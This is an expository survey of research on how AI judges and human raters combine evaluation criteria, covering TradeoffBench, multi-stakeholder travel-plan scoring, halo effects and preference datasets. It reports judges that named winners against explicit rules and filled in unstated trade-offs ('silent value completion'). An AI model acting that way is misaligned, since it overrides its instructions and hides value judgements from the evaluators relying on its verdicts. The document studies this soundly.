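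With a penalty of 8, the short answer would win. The positive points total 10, so with any penalty above 10, an answer with the dangerous advice would always rank below one that earned nothing. A physician can therefore use points to disqualify answers that contain certain advice, but only by setting the penalty above the total of the positive points. Adding positive criteria later could raise that total above the penalty.

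A gate doesn't have this weakness. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, disqualifies answers that don't address the user's request. Without this rule, a system could get a high grounding score by saying very little. Suppose one system addresses all of 100 requests, and 85 of its answers are fully grounded. Another addresses 80 requests, with 72 fully grounded answers, and responds to the other 20 with vague remarks that the document supports. If only grounding counts, the second system scores 92 and the first scores 85. The gate disqualifies the 20 vague answers, which lowers the second system's score to 72.

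This gate protects usefulness, whereas the gates in the earlier medicines example protected safety. It can also bring back the problem that Kalai and colleagues describe: if "the document doesn't say" fails the gate, an honest reply scores no better than an invented one, so guessing can't lower an uncertain system's score. Evaluators can avoid this by passing "the document doesn't say" when the document doesn't contain the answer.

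## Controlled experiments on how AI judges combine criteria

A points rubric or a gate sets in advance how an answer's criteria combine. Many evaluators instead give an AI judge a list of criteria and ask which answer is better, leaving the trade-offs to the judge. Experimenters can find out how judges make these trade-offs by holding everything else fixed, such as the criterion scores or the content of the answer.

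### Exact scores and a rule against guessing

A judge that picks the wrong winner may have misread the answers or combined the criteria badly. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, that separates these two failures. A program writes simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, along with answers that pass or fail each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Because the program controls which criteria each answer passes, the experimenters know the true scores.

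One task is to say whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers are correct, follow the format and contain the required word. Neither dominates the other, because answer A includes both supporting facts required by the rubric but exceeds the nine-word limit, while answer B meets the limit but leaves out one of the facts.

In the main test, the judge never sees the answers. It gets a list of five entries, one for each unnamed criterion, showing that A leads, B leads or the two are tied. It also gets a rule that covers every case. If only one answer has any leads, the judge must name it. If all five entries are ties, it must report that the answers are equal. If both answers have leads, it must report that the comparison is underdetermined. The instructions forbid the judge to infer weights or priorities or to decide by the majority of criteria.

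The 700 tasks gave 4,200 pairs of answers. One answer dominated in 2,566 of them, 289 were equal and 1,345 were conflicts. Pan and colleagues tested six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. None of them wrote out reasoning before the verdict. All six were right on every dominance pair and every equal pair, but they also named winners in conflicts:

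| Judge | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Same winner after the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |

The judges scored perfectly on the other pairs, so they could read the lists and apply two thirds of the rule, but they often failed to withhold a verdict.

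The available labels also mattered. In another version, the judge had to use one label, "tie", for both equal answers and conflicts. On a subset of 849 conflicts, adding a separate label for conflicts cut the share in which Phi-4-14B named a winner from 37% to 19%. The share also fell for four other judges, but rose from 72% to 78% for GLM-4-9B. Evaluators who want a judge to defer should therefore give it a separate option for doing so, as with human raters, but this may not be enough.

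### Counting criteria

The last column of the table comes from a second run that presented A and B in reverse order. The six judges had named 2,233 winners in the original order, and only 577 of those choices stayed the same after the swap. For 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B named the first answer in both orders. Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the answer with more leads came first.

All 577 surviving choices went to the answer that led on more criteria, the majority rule that the instructions forbade. In 518 of the conflicts, A and B led on the same number of criteria, and no judge named a stable winner in any of them. The 577 choices cover only 282 distinct pairs because several judges made the same choice on the same pair. Pan and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been following one favoured position in the list, but the best single position matched only 441 of the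 choices.

Following the majority in effect weights every criterion equally. Suppose answer A leads on four criteria and answer B on one. With equal weights, A wins by 0.6. If B's criterion is weighted 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, B wins by 0.2. Since the list didn't name the criteria, a judge couldn't tell whether B's single lead was on correctness or on the required word. A judge that counts leads would choose a wrong answer that is complete, brief and well formatted over a correct one that fails on those points.

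### Reasoning, and the format of the scores

Pan and colleagues then tested all 243 possible lists of five entries, 180 of which are conflicts. Three judges judged each list in both orders, in three formats and in three separate runs, giving 9,720 judgements of conflicts. With reasoning switched on, the judges named a winner in only two of these and got every dominance and equality check right. Qwen3-8B made one of the two errors by overlooking an entry, while EXAONE-4.0-32B identified a four-to-one conflict but still named the majority's choice.

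With reasoning off, the same three judges named winners in 2,075 of the 9,720 judgements, or 21%. The rate depended heavily on the format. Qwen3-8B named a winner in 79% of conflicts when the entries were verbal codes, in 28% when they were plus and minus signs with numbers, and in 8% when they were in a table. A judge that weighed trade-offs consistently would not vary this much with the layout, so many of these verdicts look more like reading errors. Some of the judges also failed dominance checks in this test, which suggests the same explanation.

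The improvement required more tokens, up to 1,511 for verdicts with reasoning compared with at most 17 for those without. When an evaluator already has the scores and a rule, a few lines of code will apply the rule without error. Judges are more useful for reading the answers and, if the evaluator wants, proposing a trade-off, since code can't do either.

### Winners without a stated trade-off

Pan and colleagues next gave three reasoning judges the full text of the answers. They showed each judge 200 conflicts in both orders, for 400 presentations. When the prompt included the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol never named a winner, while Qwen3.8-27B did so 31 times and Qwen3-8B 84 times.

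GPT-6.1 Sol behaved differently when the prompt listed the criteria without a rule for combining them, naming a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. In all 176, its own scores showed a conflict between the criteria. In 153 of them, those scores matched the true scores exactly, so misreading can't explain most of these verdicts. In 119, it didn't state the premise that decided the winner, such as that completeness matters more than brevity. Of those responses, 52 contained only the scores and a winner. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

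Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion". The judge's trade-off doesn't belong to any stakeholder, and the person who reads the verdict can't tell whether the winner was better on every criterion or won because the judge gave brevity less weight. Someone who asks which answer is better is arguably asking for a trade-off, and human raters often give overall preferences without explaining them, but a human rater who might use the answer is reporting their own value function.

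GPT-6.1 Sol left the premise unstated less often on ordinary questions. It judged 73 pairs from MultiPref on which four human raters agreed about which answer, if either, was ahead on each criterion. When given no rule, it named a winner despite a conflict in its own scores 36 times, and left the premise unstated in six of these (17%), compared with 68% on TradeoffBench. TradeoffBench's artificial tasks may give a judge little reason to explain its verdict. The MultiPref rate is also uncertain because it rests on only 36 verdicts.

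### Several travellers, one score

A judge that gives a single score to an answer affecting several people has to weigh the people as well as the criteria. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with travel plans for groups whose members want different things. One traveller might want quiet places to take photographs, another might be unable to walk far, and a third might have little time and want to see the popular sights.

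The team started from five real requests and made versions of each for two, three, five and eight travellers. For every version they prepared a good, a middling and a poor plan, 60 plans in all. They produced 55 rewordings of each plan, meant to change its presentation but not its itinerary or how well it met each person's needs. Some discussed the travellers in a different order, some moved the passage about a traveller who had lost out, and some turned prose into bullet points. Three judges, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored everything from 1 to 10.

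A consistent judge would give all 55 rewordings the same score. For one plan with three travellers, changing only the order of discussion raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

For good and middling plans, the variance in scores across rewordings averaged 0.59 with two travellers, 1.28 with five and 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, it was 2.6 times the variance from scoring an identical text repeatedly. For poor plans, the variance across rewordings fell from 0.86 with two travellers to 0.25 with eight, perhaps because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. The evidence on group size comes from only five requests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote some of the rewordings, and any accidental change to a plan's content would look like inconsistency in the judges.

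### Estimation error and drifting weights

Zheng and colleagues explain the inconsistency with a model in which the right score is a weighted sum of the travellers' utilities. Traveller i has utility uᵢ and an intended weight wᵢ. The judge misestimates the utility by δᵢ and departs from the weight by ηᵢ, and there is some leftover error ε. Its score is

R = Σ(wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε.

Suppose all the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent of each other, and the judge's errors about different travellers' utilities are also independent. The variance of R then has these parts:

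- Estimation error contributes Σwᵢ²Var(δᵢ).
- Weight drift contributes Var(Σηᵢuᵢ).
- The two together contribute ΣVar(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ), which is small if both errors are small.
- The leftover error contributes Var(ε).

If two travellers have utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a plan scores 0.60 with equal weights. If the judge's weights shift to 60/40 in favour of the happier traveller, the score rises to 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, although neither traveller is better off. The shift would not change the score if both utilities were 0.6. Estimation error can change the score even when the utilities are equal. A judge that mistakes a utility of 0.9 for 0.8 lowers the equally weighted score by 0.05, whatever the other traveller's utility is.

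The weights always sum to 1, so drift can only move influence from one person to another. If every weight drifts by a similar amount, with the same correlation between each pair, drift contributes

n²/(n − 1) × Var(η) × V,

where n is the number of travellers and V is the variance of their utilities. For the two travellers above, V is 0.09. A drift with a standard deviation of 0.1 then contributes 4 × 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0036, which is a standard deviation of 0.06 in the score.

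Experiments need to measure whether a judge gets worse with more stakeholders, even though the formula seems to imply that it always does. Each person's weight is smaller in a larger group and may drift less. If drift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, its contribution falls as the group grows.

### How much the drift matters

To measure drift, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini to give each traveller a satisfaction score and a weight. They compared the weights for each rewording with the average weights for the same plan, and calculated how far the difference moved the total. With eight travellers, drift explained only 5.3% of the variance in scores. But on average it moved a score by 14% of the standard deviation of the scores that one plan received across its rewordings, and by 38% at the 95th percentile.

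These figures are nearly the same finding in different units. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so a source that explains 5.3% of the variance has a standard deviation that is √0.053, or 23%, of the total standard deviation. The 38% shift is about 1.6 times that. Drift was a minor source of noise that was occasionally large enough to notice.

For good and middling plans with eight travellers, the spread was about 1 point on the ten-point scale, so a 38% shift is roughly 0.4 points. One good plan for five travellers lost 0.69 points because Gemini gave less weight to three people with satisfaction scores of 8, 8 and 6, and more to two with scores of 1 and 2.

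Zheng and colleagues argue that shifts like these can mislead GRPO, a training method in which a model writes several plans for the same request and the ones that score above the group's average are reinforced. Under their assumptions, with eight plans and a judge whose noise is as large as the true differences between them, a plan one standard deviation above average gets a positive signal 86% of the time. Doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers that to 70%.

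But the 38% compares drift with the spread among rewordings of one plan, so it doesn't show how often drift reverses a choice between plans. That depends on the gaps between competing plans' scores. A shift of 0.4 will rarely matter if those gaps are typically two points, but it often will if they are typically 0.3. The drift figures also come from a single judge.

The way the judge produced its score made a larger difference. With eight travellers, and again using only Gemini and the good and middling plans, the variance across rewordings was as follows:

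| Scoring method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checklist | 2.22 |
| One overall score | 1.57 |
| Separate score for each traveller, weights chosen by the judge | 0.96 |
| Rubric of five qualities with fixed weights | 0.82 |
| Separate score for each traveller, equal weights | 0.72 |

Scoring the travellers separately reduced the variance more than fixing the weights did. Replacing the judge's weights with equal ones still cut the remaining variance by a quarter, but with two travellers it made almost no difference (0.61 against 0.60).

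The rubric is stable, but one of its attributes is whether a plan meets the travellers' constraints, and a judge who gives a single score for that has to decide whose constraints count most. Fixing the weights on the attributes doesn't determine how much weight each traveller gets. Averaging many verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because the average reflects the weights the judge tends to use, which may not be the ones the evaluator intended.

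### Fixing the weights before scoring

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DecompR, takes the weights out of the judge's hands. It sets them from the travellers' requests before anyone sees a plan. The guiding idea, borrowed from bargaining theory, is that people who give up more by joining the group should have more say. Measuring that sacrifice directly would mean planning an ideal solo trip for every traveller, so DecompR uses the difficulty of each person's requirements as a stand-in. Strict constraints add most to the difficulty score dᵢ, and softer preferences and conflicts with other travellers add less. The weights are then

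wᵢ = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ/τ).

A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small τ gives nearly all the weight to the traveller who is hardest to please.

In the paper's illustration, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3. With τ = 2, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan with satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 for these travellers scores 0.72 under equal weights but 0.55 under DecompR, because the traveller with the most constraints is the least satisfied.

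The evaluator then estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately. Software tools check facts, and a program checks strict constraints such as a budget. An AI judge handles the softer preferences, and a subjective checklist can account for at most 20% of the result.

The weights are stable and can be inspected, but they depend on a value judgement that Zheng and colleagues concede may not be the only correct one. More demanding people also receive more weight. If the easy-going traveller in the illustration declared two additional strict constraints, their difficulty score would rise from 1 to 3 and their weight from 0.09 to 0.21. People who used such a system repeatedly would learn to present their preferences as requirements.

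With eight travellers and τ = 5, the variance across rewordings was 0.75 for DecompR's weights and 0.72 for equal weights, so stability isn't a reason to prefer DecompR. The case for it has to be based on the plans it leads to.

Zheng and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,000 travel requests, using four different scoring methods as the training signal. They then measured the resulting plans on 650 new tasks, with three attempts at each:

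| Training signal | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| None (before this training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |

All four methods raised group utility. DecompR also raised fairness, while the other three made the plans less fair than before training.

The paper claims that DecompR's advantage grows on harder tasks, where travellers' wishes conflict more. Its figures support this only for fairness, where the lead over a single overall score rises from 2.7% on easy tasks to 9.7% on medium ones and 11.2% on hard ones. The lead in utility shrinks from 11.2% to 10.0% and then 5.8%.

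It is also unclear which part of DecompR produced the improvement. The method changes the weights, scores each traveller separately and checks facts with software, all at once, and the comparison has no version with equal weights. The rubric's result suggests that stable scores are not enough to make a good training signal. Its scores varied about half as much as single overall scores did with eight travellers, yet it produced slightly lower utility.

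### Can a judge score attributes separately?

Taking the weighting away from the judge helps only if the separate scores measure the criteria they are named for. Pan and colleagues' work with MultiPref gives reason to doubt that they do. The human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted in 23 of the 73 answer pairs. The researchers told four reasoning judges to name a winner only if one answer dominated the other. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable responses, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46.

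Every judge followed the rule, since the winner always dominated on the judge's own scores. Where the raters put one answer ahead on, say, helpfulness and the other ahead on truthfulness, the judge scored one answer at least as high as the other on every criterion. No rule for combining scores can detect this conflict, because it is already missing from the judge's scores.

This would happen if a judge's overall impression influenced its score for each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. In the medicines example, answer A is better on grounding, harm and cost, and B is better on completeness. A judge that liked A overall might score the two as equally complete. A would then appear to dominate B, and the pharmacist, who cares mostly about completeness, would not learn of the trade-off.

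Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. They studied six answers to each of 65 questions, all written from retrieved documents. People wrote half the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Five crowd workers answered seven comparison questions about each pair of answers, such as which was easier to follow, covered more aspects of the topic, explained things in more detail or was better overall. GPT-4o then judged some of the same pairs, once with all seven comparison questions in one prompt and once with a separate prompt for each.

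The crowd workers' judgments of different qualities were only moderately correlated. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, averaged 0.37 across pairs of qualities, ranging from 0.57 for breadth and depth of coverage to 0.18 for breadth and ease of following. For GPT-4o, Gienapp and colleagues report Spearman's ρ instead. Each quality's average correlation with the others was between 0.64 and 0.81 when one prompt covered all the qualities, and between 0.74 and 0.86 when each had its own prompt.

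The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, since Kendall's is usually lower for the same data. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.37 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.53. This conversion is only a rough guide for verdicts with three possible values, but it suggests that the choice of coefficient explains only part of the gap.

Asking about each quality in a separate prompt made the halo effect slightly worse, although it is the obvious remedy. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that a judge distinguishes qualities better when the prompt lists them together. Separate prompts did make GPT-4o more consistent on most questions when the order of the two answers was swapped. On which answer better addressed the query, its self-agreement rose from 0.65 to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the human labels stayed between 0.00 and 0.16 under both methods, so the added consistency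 did not make the judge more accurate.

The human labels are also far from perfect. Agreement among the crowd workers averaged 0.19, and 0.41 after the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter. GPT-4o had also written half the answers, and it might have rated those higher on everything if it was biased toward its own style. Because the judge dates from August 2024 and the study left out factual correctness and consistency with sources, it is weak evidence about how well a current judge separates correctness from grounding. The study does show that seven columns of scores may contain much less information than seven independent measures would, so an evaluator should check the correlations between columns before treating them as an attribute vector.

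### Precision and recall in legal answers

Judges may do better with qualities that they can break down into small checks. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) tried this on legal questions in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, using a method called DeCE. It gives separate scores for recall (how many of the required points an answer includes) and precision (how much of the answer is accurate and relevant). A language model draws up the criteria for each question from an expert's reference answer, so the judge checks specific points instead of forming a general impression of completeness.

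DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with legal experts' scores, compared with 0.35 for an AI judge that gave one overall score and 0.48 for existing methods that score several general qualities. Experts had to revise about 12% of the criteria the language model wrote. Like Gienapp and colleagues' results, the low correlation for general qualities suggests that dividing a score into several named parts achieves little unless the judge has something definite to check for each part.

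The split also showed that general-purpose models tended to do better on recall, and specialised legal models on precision. A single score can hide this difference. An answer with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 has the same F1 score (a common average of the two) as an answer with those values reversed, 0.69. A lawyer looking for every argument worth checking might prefer the answer with higher recall, while a client who will act on the answer without checking it needs precision.

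DeCE needs an expert's reference answer for every question, which is practical for a benchmark but not for scoring live answers to new questions.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

To choose between AI judges, evaluators usually ask several people to rate each item, reduce the ratings to one "gold" label, often by majority vote, and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this procedure can select a worse judge when an item has more than one reasonable rating.

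Suppose raters must mark 100 answers as harmful or not harmful. Sixty are clear cases and 40 are borderline. The raters would accept either label for the borderline answers, but when the form forces a choice, they pick "not harmful". One judge labels all 60 clear cases correctly and marks the borderline ones as harmful, so it agrees with the raters' labels 60% of the time. Another judge gets 15 of the clear cases wrong but marks the borderline ones as not harmful, so it agrees 85% of the time. An evaluator who selects for agreement will choose the second judge, even though the raters would have accepted every label the first one gave.

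Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, then comparing judges against those sets. Across 11 rating tasks, judges chosen using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by their method. The problem disappears when every item has only one defensible rating.

Forcing human raters to name an overall winner in every comparison would also penalise a judge for following TradeoffBench's rule, because a judge that correctly reports a conflict as underdetermined would get no credit. A judge that counts criteria would match the raters some of the time, so an evaluator who looks only at agreement would prefer it.

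## Studies of human raters and their stated priorities

An evaluator who picks an AI judge for its agreement with people also needs to know why people disagree. Two raters may want different things from an answer, or they may want the same things but judge its qualities differently. A company can satisfy different preferences by offering different answers, but that won't help a rater who has misread a correct one. Studies that collect scores on each criterion as well as an overall verdict can partly separate the two causes.

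### HUMAINE: 28 models and 23,404 people

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe how they built HUMAINE, the dataset on which Pan and colleagues tried out bounded weights. All three work for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and has a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter.

In one study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or called a tie on each of four criteria: core task performance and reasoning; communication style and presentation; interaction fluidity and adaptiveness; and trust, ethics and safety. Participants also chose an overall winner.

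Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

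Some of this movement is probably chance, because each of the 22 demographic groups supplied only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But chance should affect the three kinds of group about equally, so it can't easily explain why the shift for age is nearly twice the shift for politics.

The study also contains evidence for a single ranking. Its results section lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first overall and on all four criteria, although its discussion section lists a DeepSeek model as the leader on communication style. If the results section is right, the separate scores would not help a buyer who could choose any of the 28 models. They would be more useful to a buyer who had ruled out Gemini, because Grok 3 ranked second on core tasks but eighth on communication style, and Magistral Medium ranked second on fluidity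 but twelfth on trust, ethics and safety.

### Ties on safety

Participants rated the models as tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but as tied overall in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people too little to go on. Most conversations were requests for information on topics such as health, sport and cooking, and a conversation about sport rarely tests a model's ethics. The ties therefore don't show that participants care little about safety.

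Ties also make a ranking less certain. Petrova and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter, ν, for ties. If A leads B by η, the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^(−η). Between evenly matched models, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. With a lead of 0.5, A wins 67% of comparisons when ν is 0.22 and 28% when ν is 3.7, although it wins 73% of the untied comparisons either way. The ranking on trust, ethics and safety depends on the roughly one third of comparisons that were not tied, so Magistral Medium's twelfth place there is less certain than its second place on fluidity.

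Older participants called ties more often. People aged 18 to 34 called a tie on the overall winner 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for those aged 55 and over. On core tasks, the rates were 32% and 39%. A leaderboard that leaves out ties would ignore older people's indecision.

### How often the criteria conflict

In the later release of HUMAINE that Pan and colleagues analysed, the winning model Pareto-dominated the other in 78.0% of comparisons, but most of these involved ties. It led on all four criteria in only 17.3% of all comparisons, and led on some and tied on the rest in 60.7%.

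The counts that Pan and colleagues report also show how often participants' overall verdicts went against the model that led on more criteria:

| Position of the model that led on more criteria | Comparisons | Overall verdict went to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Behind on none | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Ahead on three, behind on one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Ahead on two, behind on one, tied on one | 2,222 | 13.1% |

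The percentages exclude comparisons that the participant called an overall tie. In the remaining 3,715 comparisons, the models tied on every criterion or each led on the same number of criteria.

An equally weighted sum picks the model that leads on more criteria. Across the three rows, it contradicted the participant's overall verdict in only 1.9% of cases. This is strong evidence that one simple formula can summarise most people's verdicts, at least in casual conversation. It also means that the AI judges that counted criteria on TradeoffBench, against their instructions, were using a method that usually matches human verdicts.

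The formula does worse when a trade-off is involved. Among cases with an overall winner where one model led on three criteria and the other led on one, participants preferred the second model in 14 of 225 (6.2%) when it led on trust, ethics and safety, and in 14 of 498 (2.8%) when it led on another criterion. The counts are small, but they suggest that people give trust, ethics and safety somewhat more weight than the other criteria.

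### Using other people's scores

The 1.9% error rate depends on knowing each participant's own scores. Evaluators usually want to predict what someone will think of an answer, so they have to use scores from other people or from an AI judge.

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of this substitution using MultiPref's ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, four people rated each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs of answers, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowd workers.

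The researchers applied the dominance rule to each rater's own criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. They then did the same with the average scores of the other three raters. In 2,707 cases, both sets of scores produced a winner and the rater had an overall preference. The winner differed from the rater's preference in 16 of these cases (0.6%) when the rule used the rater's own scores and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the other raters' average.

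Differences in weights can't explain this gap, because a dominant answer wins whenever every criterion has some weight. A rater who prefers the other answer must have scored at least one criterion differently, so raters differ in how they perceive an answer's attributes as well as in how they weigh them.

Averaging wasn't the cause either. On a set of 2,175 cases, the error rate was 29.9% with the scores of one other rater and 27.1% with the average of all three, a difference within the margin of error. With the rater's own scores, it was 0.6%. The rater's own scores led to fewer errors for 73 of the 80 raters in the test and to more errors for none.

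Agreement with a rater is only a proxy for the rater's benefit. A patient who overlooks a wrong dose will score the answer as truthful and vote for it. Scores from three other raters who notice the mistake will predict that vote badly but will be a better guide to what is good for the patient. Pan and colleagues measured only agreement, so the 28.8% includes cases like this, along with careless scoring and real differences of opinion.

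How raters weigh the criteria also matters. In seven of the 23 MultiPref pairs where all four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, raters named opposite overall winners. In four of those seven, the raters who disagreed had given identical criterion scores, including how strongly each criterion favoured an answer. Raters never named opposite winners in the 50 pairs where the agreed scores showed that one answer dominated the other or that the two were equal. The sample is tiny, but people who saw the same strengths and weaknesses did sometimes draw different conclusions.

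### Do raters fit their scores to their verdict?

An error rate as low as 0.6% suggests that human raters, like AI judges, may be subject to a halo effect. If raters choose their criterion scores to match the answer they already prefer, the scores will always agree with the verdict, even if the criteria had little influence on it.

In PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, participants rated AI answers and then explained their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the reasons participants gave with their ratings of the chosen answer on attributes such as helpfulness, and with measurable features of the text. Participants who said an attribute had decided their choice also tended to rate the chosen answer highly on it, with a standardised association of 0.55. The association between their reasons and the text features was below 0.05. Participants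 gave the reasons and the attribute ratings together, after choosing, so Chen and colleagues caution that participants may have reconstructed both from the choice.

Raters don't fit every score to their verdict, though. If HUMAINE participants tied on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons and on the overall winner in only 10%, they chose an overall winner despite a tie on that criterion in at least 55%. Many people evidently didn't credit their favourite with an advantage they hadn't seen. The 23 conflicts in MultiPref on which four raters agreed would also be hard to explain if each rater had marked a favourite ahead on everything.

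An evaluator could measure the effect by asking some raters only for criterion scores and others for scores and a verdict. If the second group reported fewer conflicts on the same answers, the verdicts would be influencing the scores. Until someone runs that test, the 78% dominance rate in HUMAINE is best treated as an upper estimate of how often people see no trade-off.

### Asking raters for their weights

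If raters can disagree about the same trade-off, an evaluator needs to find out each rater's weights. On HUMAINE, Pan and colleagues set bounds on the weights themselves, and no participant endorsed them. The limits of 0.2 and 0.4 added only the three-to-one splits, which were 2.5% of comparisons. The error rate on these cases was 3.9%, but it is based on only 28 contradictions, so by their calculation the true rate could be as high as 5.7%.

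On MultiPref, they instead inferred the weights from each rater's earlier choices, which settled another 2.3% of later comparisons at the limit of four choices. Their results for other limits show whether a longer history helps:

| Maximum choices per rater | Raters whose choices fitted no weights | Verdicts added | Added verdicts that contradicted the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62 | 8.2% |
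| 2 | 1 | 92 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 110 | 15.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 98 | 16.8% |

The error rate rose with more choices, and the number of added verdicts fell between four choices and eight. If each rater had applied one fixed weighted sum to their own scores, every added verdict would have been right, and more choices could only have added verdicts. Verdicts fell because the method went back to plain dominance whenever no set of weights fitted a rater's choices. The rise in the error rate could be chance, since it depends on at most 16 errors, but there is no sign that a longer history helped.

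The method found weights for 78 of the 80 raters, but this result is less impressive than it looks because 14 of them made no choices that could narrow the weights.

Asking the person about the trade-off at hand is better than relying on declared bounds or inferred weights. The declared bounds were more accurate, mainly because they settled only lopsided conflicts. The inferred weights covered harder cases and were wrong about one time in seven.

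### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Asking people what matters to them would be simpler, and many AI products do this in their settings. PRISM lets researchers check such stated priorities against behaviour. Before using any model, participants rated the importance of seven attributes from 0 to 100. Average ratings ranged from 54 for reflecting the participant's own values to 89 for being factual and 90 for being helpful. Participants then held about six conversations each, and in the first turn of each conversation they rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt.

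Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, while the same relative increase in refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points. Cautious phrases, used as a measure of safety, made almost no difference, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.

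This doesn't prove that people misreport their priorities, because the text features may be poor measures of the attributes. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, for example, as a sign that an answer was factual and informative, but participants' own impressions of factuality hardly depended on them. The researchers therefore measured each attribute in three ways and checked whether people who said they cared more about it also rewarded it more:

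| Measure of the attribute | Extra rating points for people who gave it higher priority |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen for that attribute | 0.08 |
| A mix of twelve text features fitted to participants' impressions | 0.42 |
| Other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

Each figure is how much more reward went with a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure when stated priority was one standard deviation higher. The first is indistinguishable from zero. The third is clearly positive, so people who said they valued creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative.

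The third measure describes a model's general reputation rather than the particular answer. The seven reputations are closely related, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models, so a model that people found factual was usually one they also found helpful. However, when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average effect dropped to −0.06. Stated priorities therefore contain information about specific attributes, but they are hard to translate into measurable features of a text.

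Participants' concrete requests were more informative about their preferences on length. After each conversation, they could write comments in their own words. Those who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer answers rewarded it more. The link also held for requests made before the rating. Participants' relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length. An evaluator who wants to know how a pharmacist values completeness against brevity should ask about answer length rather than the importance of being "informative".

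### Can a few ratings reveal someone's weights?

Chen and colleagues estimate that people differ considerably in how much they reward length. On a scale adjusted for each person's spread of ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

Identifying those people is much harder. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations showed that six conversations would produce correlations this low even if the differences between people were real and stable. The evidence for stable differences also depends on the model, because a method with weaker assumptions gave a range for length wide enough to include zero.

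When each person has given only a few ratings, a developer does better to improve the shared score than to fit a separate one for each person. A model fitted to everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers in conversations it hadn't seen. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and none of the methods that used stated priorities improved it detectably. A better model of the whole population, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

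Demographic information lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, which is compatible with HUMAINE's finding about age. When models have similar scores, a small average difference between age groups can move a model several places in the rankings, but it barely helps predict which answer a particular 60-year-old will prefer. Group rankings can therefore be useful for choosing one model for a service aimed at older people and still be a poor way to personalise answers.

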